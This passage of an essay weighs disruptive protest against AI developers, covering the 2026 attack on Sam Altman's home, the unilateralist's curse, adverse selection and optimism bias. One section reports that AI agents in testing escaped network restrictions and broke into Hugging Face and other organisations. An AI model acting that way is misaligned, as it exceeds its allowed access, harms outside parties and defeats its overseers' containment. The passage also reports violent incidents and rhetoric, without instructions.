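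Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama carried out both acts and meant to kill Altman. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he smashed the company's glass doors with a chair, and that police found kerosene and a document threatening Altman. The document also warned of humanity's "impending extinction". California charged him with the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. Federal prosecutors added charges over an unregistered firearm and the use of explosives, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

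Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (SFist, *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House*, 2026). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime, at best" (Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, 2026). She says he was suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). At that point no court had decided whether he was guilty.

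Police have also tried to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may have known nothing about his alleged plans.

Moreno-Gama had some contact with both campaign groups. PauseAI says he joined its public forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says he joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes. Both groups say he was never a member, and nobody has shown that either encouraged the attack.

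PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute condemned violence afterwards. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both campaign groups, blamed apocalyptic warnings for radicalising vulnerable young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

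The attack caused immediate problems for lawful campaigners. When Holly Elmore of PauseAI US landed in Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, reporters wanted to ask her about the firebomb. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were worried about being associated with the incident. These problems don't show that public support for AI regulation fell.

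Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about the attack or asking how to contribute to a bail fund. These users are not a representative sample, and people can enjoy an attack on a rich executive without supporting a pause. No published poll appears to have measured opinion on AI regulation, PauseAI or Stop AI immediately before and after the attack.

### Did protest cause the 2026 pauses?

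AI developers paused some of their work in 2026, after campaigners had been asking them to for three years. The companies had also just suffered serious failures, so the timing alone doesn't show that the campaigners caused the pauses.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision.) According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some training for its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models also breached three outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for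 several weeks.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links that decision to an agent that escaped restrictions during training. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These explanations are believable because the pauses covered work connected with the incidents. A company whose software has just broken into another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop and find out why. The pauses were also less than any of the campaign groups had asked for. OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks, without a ban, democratic control or any promise of a collective pause.

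OpenAI announced its August pause on the 18th, four days after Kaufmyn went to jail, but this timing is weak evidence that disruption led to the pause. OpenAI had known since 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which could also explain the decision. Protesters were active through much of the year, so almost any decision by an AI developer would have come soon after a protest somewhere.

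The incidents may also have increased the protests. Yeni Şafak presents the November march as following months of alarming behaviour by AI systems. If a break-in leads a company to pause and also leads frightened people to march, protests and pauses will tend to occur together even if neither causes the other.

No AI developer appears to have publicly credited protesters, but company statements can't rule out a smaller effect. An executive who gave way to protesters would have good reason not to admit it, because admitting it would encourage more protests. Public concern might also have made a pause easier to explain to investors, or made executives more willing to announce it. To find out, we would need internal documents or testimony from people involved in the decisions.

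The employees' letter is more likely than the blockades to have influenced the companies. In September 2026, two months after employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". These statements came closer to the marchers' demand for a collective pause than anything the companies had said earlier, but Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The similar wording suggests that Amodei had the employees' letter in mind, though both texts might have been responses to the same rapid progress and incidents.

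It is hard to tell from polls whether protesters prepared the public for any of this. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, American voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. That suggests broad discontent with AI, but the question was not about the protesters. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Protesters had therefore not yet made their central fear a leading public concern, which is unsurprising, since few people had heard of them.

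Politicians have not clearly credited disruption either. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. According to Khan, he cited recent incidents and the danger of misuse, including biological threats. In February, he had also met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their research institute. The two wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. That conversation is more likely to have influenced him than protesters chaining a door in San Francisco. But Soares also spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in March, so people who meet senators sometimes speak at protests too.

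## The unilateralist's curse

Nobody has good evidence of how a blockade affects the campaign against advanced AI, so people considering one have to estimate its value themselves. Their estimates will differ, and those with the highest estimates will go ahead. If the blockade would do harm, the people who carry it out will be the ones who most overestimated its value.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. The action happens too often, because the most optimistic of them decides. One of the paper's examples is the arrival of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two,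 reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, regardless of how many other people had held back.

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the average estimate is about right, the winner has probably paid too much.

### The model and an example

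Suppose that N people are considering the same action, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. The action's true value is unknown and doesn't depend on who takes it. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is independent of the other people's errors and equally likely to make the estimate too high or too low. Anyone whose estimate is above a threshold, here zero, acts.

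Let F be the chance that one person's estimate falls below the threshold. The chance that all N people hold back is Fᴺ, so the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − Fᴺ.

Now suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person acts only if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time, so F is about 0.84. With five people, the chance that someone acts is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With twenty people, it is about 97%. The chance rises because more people could make a large error, even though each person's judgment is no worse.

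Honest, random mistakes are enough to cause the problem in this example, where nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism. Such a bias would make it worse. The curse is most serious for actions that are only moderately harmful, because few people mistake a terrible idea for a good one. If the true value were −2, there would be only an 11% chance that at least one of the five would act.

### Three remedies

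Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They suggest three ways to do this.

The obvious remedy is for people to pool their information before anyone acts, in the hope of agreeing on a better estimate. But this takes time, people may not know who else is considering the same action, and they may still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

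People who can't consult one another can raise their thresholds for acting, just as a careful bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. Someone considering a blockade would ask what it would be worth if everyone else who had thought about it had decided against it, since those decisions are evidence that the others saw a drawback. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if true values are centred on zero and vary as much as people's errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

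The last remedy is to defer to a group or a rule when acting while continuing to think independently, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". People might obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines the following year.

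One way to compare the remedies is to apply each one to five people with the same random errors as before. A good remedy should usually prevent an action with a true value of −1 and usually allow one with a true value of +1.

| How the five people decide | Chance of action if its true value is −1 | Chance of action if its true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts whose estimate is above 0 | 58% | Almost 100% |
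| Anyone acts whose estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 prevents most of the mistakes and rarely blocks a good action, because only one of the five people needs to recognise it. But for a lone person, the same change would cut the chance of carrying out a good action from 84% to 50%. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how many others could act, which protesters can only guess. With twenty people, a threshold of 1 still leaves a 37% chance that someone carries out the harmful action. They would need a threshold of about 1.4 to reduce that chance to 16%, the same as for one person with a threshold of 0.

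### The 2023 exchange about blockading OpenAI

In 2023 Alistair Stewart, a student interested in civil disobedience, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why people weren't taking direct action for a pause in AI development. His list of possible tactics included pickets, roadblocks, occupations and sabotage of computing equipment. A commenter replied that this might be a case of the unilateralist's curse and that people should be careful.

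Stewart first took this to mean that one well-meaning government might pause and leave worse ones to develop AI. The commenter explained that the worry was about the protesters. If many people in their community consider blockading OpenAI, most might conclude that a blockade could do serious harm, while a small minority thinks the effects would be good and goes ahead. The commenter advised anyone in that minority to consult a larger group, think harder and listen to the objections.

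Stewart asked whether the same applied to blockades of fossil fuel companies. The commenter thought it applied less, partly because there had already been so many climate protests that another was unlikely to set the tone for later ones. The commenter leaned against direct action over AI but was not certain it was a mistake. Stewart's replies defended the case for a moratorium and for climate protest but did not explain why a minority should trust its own judgement over the majority's.

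In October 2024 a small group did what the commenter had imagined. A week before the planned sit-in, an organiser posted *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* on the same forum, where it received a net score of −13. The organiser had shared and discussed the plan, as Bostrom and colleagues first recommend, but the group went ahead despite the disapproval. The score is weak evidence that the plan was bad, because voters may have disliked the press release's claim that stopping AI would be easy, and few of them had probably studied protest. Still, the curse gives an organiser a reason to treat such a reaction as information about the plan, not just as opposition to overcome.

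### How well a blockade fits the model

The model's figures hold only if people's errors are independent. People who worry about AI often read the same writers and attend the same events, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in the twenty people's errors comes from a mistake they all share, the chance that at least one of them carries out the harmful action falls from 97% to about 65%. But pooling their estimates also becomes less useful. If they act on the average, they will still act wrongly about 8% of the time, compared with about four times in a million with independent errors.

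One reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, gave the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. A simple count would show a large majority for the guru's view, though it is one person's judgement. Similarly, twenty critics of a blockade who all rely on the same essay provide much weaker evidence than twenty who studied different campaigns and reached the same conclusion independently.

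A blockade also usually needs several people. If it takes six and twenty are considering it, the chance that at least six overrate it enough to join is about 8% in the original example. If a hundred are considering it, the chance is over 99%. Needing companions is therefore a useful safeguard in a small community, but a weak one when an organiser can recruit online from a large one. People recruited for their enthusiasm were also likely to agree already, so the agreement of six such people does not amount to six independent endorsements.

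The model also assumes that everyone shares a goal and disagrees only about how to achieve it. This is roughly true of many people who want to prevent AI from causing human extinction, but not of everyone who protests against AI companies. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes conflicts, unexpected alliances and very different tactics among the groups. A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* feared that a coalition with environmentalists, opponents of image generators and lobbyists for copyright holders would pursue policies that had little to do with extinction, or that strengthened the largest companies.

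A safety researcher who disapproves of a student sit-in about jobs may have different priorities, so the students can learn little from that disapproval about whether the sit-in will help them. The model also doesn't cover someone who, like Roger Hallam, feels a duty to disrupt regardless of the results, because no estimate of the results would change their decision. But the warning applies in full when people share a goal and one group's blockade could damage everyone's chances of reaching it.

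Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when an action is irreversible. A blockade ends when police remove the protesters, and most blockades will soon be forgotten. A new law against protest, or a settled view that only one political party worries about AI, is much harder to undo. Moderate groups also can't easily repair a reputation that someone else has damaged. The attack on Sam Altman's home was violence, not disruption, but Fortune reported that campaign groups faced questions afterwards, which shows that one person's decision can harm others.

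Finally, in the model it matters only whether anyone acts. Once Austin's rabbits had spread, a second shipment would have changed very little. But each protest is a new decision, and people can learn from the last one. Protests are also no longer new. Shu's overview of demonstrations includes Sunrise Movement members outside Altman's house and campaigners against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. A tenth blockade is less likely than the first to set the public's lasting impression of people who fear AI, so the commenter's argument about setting the tone was stronger in 2023 than it is now. It still applies to a new tactic, or to the first blockade in a country that has not had one.

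Repeated protests can gradually use up the public's patience, as Last Generation's may have done in Germany. But small, repeated actions at least let a group stop when the results are bad. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, makes a similar point about business. Most new companies fail, and their founders may have overrated their chances, yet society benefits because so many people try. This is a fair defence of small protests whose failures do little harm, but it doesn't cover protests whose failures mainly hurt other campaigners.

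### When deferring is a mistake

A rule of deference can silence a minority that is right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), describes it as embarrassing that their principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The 2016 paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them.

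*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. It argues that people already hesitate to act alone because of loyalty, fear of punishment and a natural tendency to conform, and that a principle of conformity would be another obstacle. Critics of a risky plan should instead point to the specific harm they expect.

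Famous dissenters are a poor sample, because people remember those who turned out to be right. Many of these cases also don't fit the model, which assumes that everyone involved shares the same goal. Slave owners disagreed with Tubman about whether enslaved people should be free at all. Readers of the essay made the same objection about Galileo and Ellsberg, whose opponents may not have shared their goals. Ellsberg would also look less isolated if the imagined vote included the American public and not only people with security clearances.

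Protesters then need to decide whose opinions to seek. A vote among Stop AI's members would probably favour a blockade, because people who disapprove of blockades rarely join. Bostrom and colleagues worry about this kind of skew and suggest including people who chose never to acquire the ability to act. The obvious people to consult about a blockade are other campaigners who share the goal and would suffer if it went badly; asking the AI developers for permission would be pointless.

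The point about existing pressure to conform is stronger than the list of heroes. Bostrom and colleagues accepted in 2013 that if people are already too deferential for other reasons, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Someone who has kept quiet for fear of looking foolish should not raise their threshold for acting any further, but someone whose friends all admire people who get arrested is under pressure to act and should raise it.

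Deferring to the law would rule out civil disobedience altogether. PauseAI's code of conduct rules it out for the group's own protests, which makes sense for a group that thinks lawful campaigning can work. But people who break the law for a cause often think the law protects the wrong side, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that their rule may sometimes mean deferring to biased institutions. Consulting fellow campaigners avoids this problem, since they can judge whether an illegal protest would help without assuming that the law is right.

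### Vetoes and private costs

Too much caution can produce the same problem in reverse. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the argument to people who can block an action. Suppose a plan has a true value of +1 and all five members of a group must agree to it. If each member has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that someone blocks it is 58%, and with twenty members it is 97%. The most pessimistic person decides, so good plans fail as often as bad ones went ahead when anyone could act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse, an Explanation* gives the example of a grant that every manager of a fund must approve.

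Campaigners should therefore not require everyone's consent before a protest. A majority vote is much safer, because several people have to be mistaken before it produces a wrong decision in either direction. In practice, a few people may still have a lot of power to stop a protest. In 2023 a software engineer used a forum to propose a week-long picket of OpenAI, and readers downvoted the proposal. A moderator had approved it so that the engineer could get feedback, and had warned him about the curse. When the engineer posted a more concrete plan without answering the criticism, the moderator took it down. The plan had obvious faults, including the lack of a clear demand, and the engineer remained free to picket. But a moderator who removes a plan is also acting alone and can also be wrong.

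A commenter on Davis's post thought that ordinary voting on a forum helps, because most posts are minor and people learn from how others vote. But votes can't undo serious harm, such as publishing someone's private address. Similarly, criticism afterwards is usually enough for a small picket, but campaigners need to hear objections in advance if a protest could permanently damage the cause.

Useful actions can also happen too rarely, because the person who acts suffers most of the harm. If a blockade did bring a safer AI policy closer, everyone would benefit, but only people like Wynd Kaufmyn would go to jail. Many who thought it worthwhile would leave it to somebody else. The prospect of jail therefore works like a higher threshold for acting. If it deters people as strongly as raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would, it cuts the chance that at least one of five people carries out the harmful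 action from 58% to 11%, even if none of them knows about the curse.

This is a good reason not to demand extra caution from people who already face serious personal consequences, but it holds only if those consequences deter them. Stop AI's members planned to be arrested and hoped for a trial, so the prospect of arrest may have deterred them very little. Volunteers may also differ from other people in ways that affect their judgement. And the prospect of jail makes protesters weigh the harm to their own lives, but gives them no reason to weigh the damage to a moderate group's reputation.

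### AI developers also act alone

Campaigners can reply that the companies are the more dangerous unilateralists. When PauseAI protested outside OpenAI in February 2024, it objected that the company was trying to build AI smarter than humans although hundreds of scientists had warned that this could end humanity. More than 33,000 people had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Signatures don't measure how many experts disagree, but the companies' situation has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse. If several companies can each build a dangerous system, the one that worries least will go ahead first. Companies also have commercial reasons to continue, so they may decide badly even when nobody has misjudged the danger.

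Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no protection against a mistake, and names future AI as a case that combines extreme risks, weak regulation and new technology. Many other decisions are already checked. For example, later safety tests will usually correct a researcher who wrongly thinks a molecule would make a good drug. By this standard, the curse is a much stronger argument against racing to build advanced AI than against protesters blocking a door, because police and courts can deal with the obstruction, while nobody can recall an AI system that has escaped control.

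The developers' recklessness increases what campaigners could gain from a successful blockade and what they could lose from one that discredits their cause, but it doesn't make a blockade more likely to work. It also weakens the argument for deferring to existing institutions, if those institutions are failing to restrain the companies. Campaigners who decide not to defer on those grounds still have reason to consult one another, because they would all have to live with the consequences of a mistake.

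Stop the AI Race addresses the companies' side of the problem by demanding a conditional pause, which would not require any company to stop alone. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that this demand won him over, and that he would not have joined a march that just called AI bad. But every major laboratory would have a veto, so the one least worried about AI could still prevent the pause.

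## Adverse selection and optimism bias among those who decide to act

The unilateralist's curse comes from chance errors, so it would arise even if everyone considering a blockade were equally careful and unbiased. Real volunteers also differ from the people who stay at home, and adverse selection occurs when those differences make the protest go worse. Optimism bias is the tendency to overrate the chance that one's own plans will turn out well, and it can mislead someone even when no one else is considering the action. If organisers drew blockaders by lot from everyone who fears advanced AI, adverse selection would disappear, but the blockaders could still be too optimistic.

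### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains adverse selection with used cars. An owner knows whether a car is good, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them.

In his model, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000. The average car is then worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer. But if buyers offer $15,000, owners who value their cars at more than that won't sell. The average car still on offer is worth only $7,500 to its owner and $11,250 to a buyer, so buyers reduce their offer to $11,250 and more owners withdraw. The price falls by a quarter each time until nobody sells.

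The term "adverse selection" comes from insurance. When premiums rise, healthy people are the first to cancel, which leaves the insurer with customers who claim more often. Akerlof thought this helped to explain why Americans over 65 found medical insurance so hard to buy. In a 1956 survey, 31% of them had hospital cover, compared with 63% of people aged 45 to 54.

### From used cars to blockades

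The risk of arrest affects who joins a protest, much as a high premium affects who buys insurance. It deters a parent, an immigrant on a visa or a researcher who hopes to work in government much more than it deters someone with few commitments. If the people it deters also tend to be more patient, a blockade will attract a less patient group than a march would.

Suppose 100 people would join a lawful march, and ten of them are hard to restrain when provoked. These figures are invented. If the organisers announce a blockade instead, 60 of the 90 restrained people stay away, but only two of the other ten do. The share who are hard to restrain rises from 10% to 21% (eight of 38), although nobody's character has changed. Then one of the eight fights with a security guard, a video of it spreads, and half the restrained members leave. The share is now 35%, and another incident like that would raise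 it to about half.

The group has eight difficult people, where the march would have had ten. But it has lost the people who might have calmed them down, and whose ordinary behaviour the public would otherwise have seen. Adverse selection therefore doesn't always produce more incidents, but it makes each incident more typical of the group.

The departures can also stop. Akerlof's buyers never find out which cars are good, but members of a small group get to know one another and can tell someone to leave. If they do that after the first fight, the restrained members have less reason to go.

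The selection may not be adverse. The prospect of jail may put off impulsive people looking for excitement. It may also select people less for their temperament than for circumstances that leave them with less to lose, which sociologists call biographical availability. Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail over the chained door at OpenAI, had taught at a college for more than 40 years, and someone at that stage of life has less of a career to lose.

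Avoiding arrestable action doesn't remove the problem either. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who badly misunderstood the situation. Such an alliance could be entirely lawful. But it would presumably also attract people with milder views, unlike a call for volunteers to be arrested.

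### The Freedom Summer applicants

In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam published the best-known study of who takes part in risky activism. It covers Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, during which three civil rights activists were killed. McAdam had the application forms of 720 people who went to Mississippi and 241 who applied but did not go, so he could compare the two groups using information they had given beforehand.

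The people who went belonged to more organisations than the no-shows, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. But they were "not appreciably more committed", according to a passage from McAdam's 1988 book reproduced in *Activism and social linkages* (Milan, 2017). This is evidence against the idea that risky protest attracts the people who are most certain.

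However, McAdam studied only people who had applied. They may all have been far more committed than students who never considered going, and in his own model, strong belief in a movement's values disposes people to take part. Conviction may decide who volunteers, with connections then deciding which of them turn up. His findings suggest that people who show up to a blockade are no more fanatical than those who signed up but dropped out, but they don't show how either group compares with people who fear AI and would never sign up.

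Close ties help organisers because somebody can vouch for each newcomer. Recruitment may work differently now. *Black Networks Matter*, a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, found that people mobilised one another through social media and interracial friendships rather than through close-knit networks like those of the civil rights era. Campaigns against AI also recruit online, where a newcomer may be a stranger to everyone.

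Experience may also make a group more radical, apart from any selection effect. Kirkus Reviews quotes McAdam's conclusion that the summer "resocialized and radicalized the volunteers". According to Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, his central argument is that the experience itself changed the participants, who went on to build the activism of the later 1960s. The no-shows provide only a rough comparison, because participants already had more activist friends, who might have drawn them further in anyway. A week in a San Francisco jail is also much less shocking than a summer of racist violence. But if experience does radicalise people, organisers can't solve the problem just by choosing calm recruits.

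### How groups split

Disagreements about tactics can sort a movement's members into separate groups. When Stop AI's founders left PauseAI, PauseAI lost some of its most confrontational members, and Stop AI began with nobody who objected to confrontation. The split may have made PauseAI safer, but not necessarily the whole movement, because the people who wanted to break the law no longer had to persuade those who didn't.

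The Clamshell Alliance, which occupied the Seabrook nuclear site in 1977, split in a similar way. In 1978 its leaders accepted the state's offer of a legal rally at the site instead of another occupation, and so lost their influence over the people most determined to break the law. Members who objected helped form a separate group that wanted to cut through the fence. The group tried in October 1979, but police drove the protesters back.

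Much more extreme splits occurred in Italy and West Germany in the 1970s. Donatella della Porta's *Social Movements, Political Violence, and the State* (1995) compares left-wing militants in the two countries. It describes small groups turning to violence as mass protest declined, while competing with rival groups and fighting the police. Once underground, they lost contact with people who might have argued with them. Friends often joined together, so personal ties can draw people into violence as well as restrain them. These groups are a poor guide to how often disruptive protesters become violent, because della Porta set out to study those that did.

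### Training, codes and expulsion

Wikisum's *Akerlof the market for lemons* lists guarantees, brand names and certification among the ways sellers of good used cars can get round Akerlof's problem. Campaign groups can do roughly the same by requiring training, asking existing members to vouch for newcomers, and building a reputation for enforcing a published code of conduct.

The 1977 Seabrook occupation is an encouraging example of training. Everyone who took part had to learn nonviolent methods beforehand and join a small "affinity group" whose members looked after one another. The mass arrests passed without serious violence. The occupiers might have behaved well without the training, but requiring it probably discouraged anyone who wanted a fight from joining.

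A written code of conduct takes less work, and it tells newcomers what to expect. It won't help much if nobody enforces it, or if the public doesn't know which group has which code. Strict rules can also drive away someone whose behavior is worrying before anyone has talked with him properly. This may have happened when the man accused of the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home stopped posting on Stop AI's forum.

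Expulsion has the same weakness, and it protects the group better than the cause. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, Transformer reports. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories and setting fire to them. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. He now runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction and remains a prominent voice on it. The centre could cut ties with him but couldn't stop him speaking for the movement. He was also a paid communications director, so careful hiring for a lawful job doesn't screen out alarming rhetoric either.

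Transformer also makes the opposite case. Decades of climate activism, much of it about existential stakes, did not produce a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and political organising may give angry people something better to do. If so, expelling every difficult member could make violence more likely. It would be sensible to exclude such people from blockades while keeping in touch with them, though nobody seems to have compared the results with those of expelling them outright.

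### Is optimism bias real?

Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) is the classic study of optimism bias. He asked 258 American college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Any one student might have been right, but the group as a whole was too optimistic, because its members' chances can't on average be better than the class average.

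Harris and Hahn (2011), in a critique also titled *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that unbiased people could give these answers for purely statistical reasons. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. In their example, 100 people know for certain whether they will get it, and they rate their risk from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The six who will get cancer answer +3. The other 94 correctly answer −1, because their risk is below average. The average answer is −0.76, which looks like optimism although everyone is right. The six would have to answer about +16 to bring the average to zero, but the scale stops at +3.

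Small samples make this worse, because they are more likely to include too few people who will get the disease than too many. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, which can widen the apparent gap between their own risk and the average person's.

Rare good events can help test whether people are truly optimistic or the pattern is a statistical artefact. If people are optimistic, they should overrate their chances of winning a great prize. If the pattern is an artefact, they should seem pessimistic, because most people correctly expect not to win. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism*, found pessimism about rare good events. Their explanation was psychological, that people think about their own chances and neglect everyone else's. Harris and colleagues found no optimism in five studies that allowed for the statistical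 problems. In two of them, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

The dispute is unresolved. *A primer on unrealistic optimism*, a 2015 review, still calls the bias commonplace, though with well-established limits, and notes that researchers can measure it in several ways. Harris and colleagues' conclusion applies only to the method in which people compare themselves with the average person.

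The most famous evidence of optimism bias is of little use for judging protesters. A blockade that led to a pause in AI development would be a rare good event, and Weinstein's method tends to show people being pessimistic about such events. The evidence also comes from students judging their own health, which is very different from activists judging a campaign.

Studies of people's plans are more relevant, because researchers can check predictions against what happened instead of relying on rating scales or comparisons with an average person. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked university students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Protesters' errors could be larger or smaller, because students largely control their own theses, while the success of a protest depends on police, journalists and politicians.

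### How well activists predict their own impact

No published study appears to have asked protesters to forecast the results of a particular action and then checked their forecasts. The closest evidence comes from an early version of *The activist's dilemma*, in which activists expected extreme tactics to win public support, but in the experiments those tactics reduced it. The activists were wrong about the direction of the effect, which is worse than overestimating its size, though real protests might turn out differently.

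In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people who work in American politics to predict the effects of campaign messages. They did barely better than chance. If professionals can barely predict which messages work, protesters and their critics should both doubt their intuitions about the effects of a blockade.

Two examples from Stop AI suggest overoptimism. A press release said a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI, and Kaufmyn was surprised when the jury convicted her. But press releases are meant to inspire people, so the first claim may not reflect what members privately expected. A group could test its judgement with little effort by having each member predict in writing, before a protest, how much coverage it will get and how many people will join afterwards, then comparing the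 predictions with the results.

Optimism bias and selection are also hard to tell apart. Members who think a blockade will fail tend not to come, so those who do will be more hopeful than average even if nobody's judgement is biased.

### The optimizer's curse

Someone who chooses carefully among several tactics can still expect the result to be worse than they estimated. Smith and Winkler explained why in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Every estimate contains some error, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated. If three options are all worth nothing and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With ten options it will be about 1.5. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people judge the same action, the optimizer's curse can affect one person comparing several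 actions.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is normal for options of that kind, and to move unreliable estimates further. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

adjusted estimate = m + w × (first estimate − m), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here m is the average value of similar options, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. When the error is large, w is close to 0 and the adjusted estimate is close to the average.

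Suppose protests are worth 1 point to a campaign on average, with a standard deviation of 3 (the figures are invented). A campaigner estimates that a blockade would be worth 10 points and a march 5, but has much better evidence about marches.

| Option | First estimate | Error (e) | Weight (w) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 10 | 6 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| March | 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 3.8 |

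The blockade looked twice as good as the march, but after shrinkage the march looks better. If the two estimates had been equally reliable, both would have shrunk by the same proportion and the blockade would still have looked better.

The result depends heavily on which options count as similar. Supporters of disruption could argue that blockades vary more in their effects than protests in general, since most achieve nothing and a few have very large effects. If the true values of blockades had a standard deviation of 9, the blockade's weight would be 0.69 and its adjusted value 7.2, well above the march's. Critics could reply that the average blockade does harm, which would lower the adjusted value. Neither side has the data to settle this.

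Shrinkage also raises unusually low estimates, so a critic who expects a blockade to be a disaster should usually expect a milder outcome. It corrects only for random error, so a campaigner who overrates every tactic by 5 points needs to subtract those 5 points before shrinking the estimate.

### Biases among the critics

People who oppose disruptive protest can make mistakes too. One is status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things already are. In a survey of California electricity customers, one group had a reliable supply and another had frequent cuts. About 60% of each group preferred the service it had. Only about 6% of those with a reliable supply would accept frequent cuts for a 30% lower bill, and only about 6% of those with frequent cuts would pay 30% more for a reliable supply.

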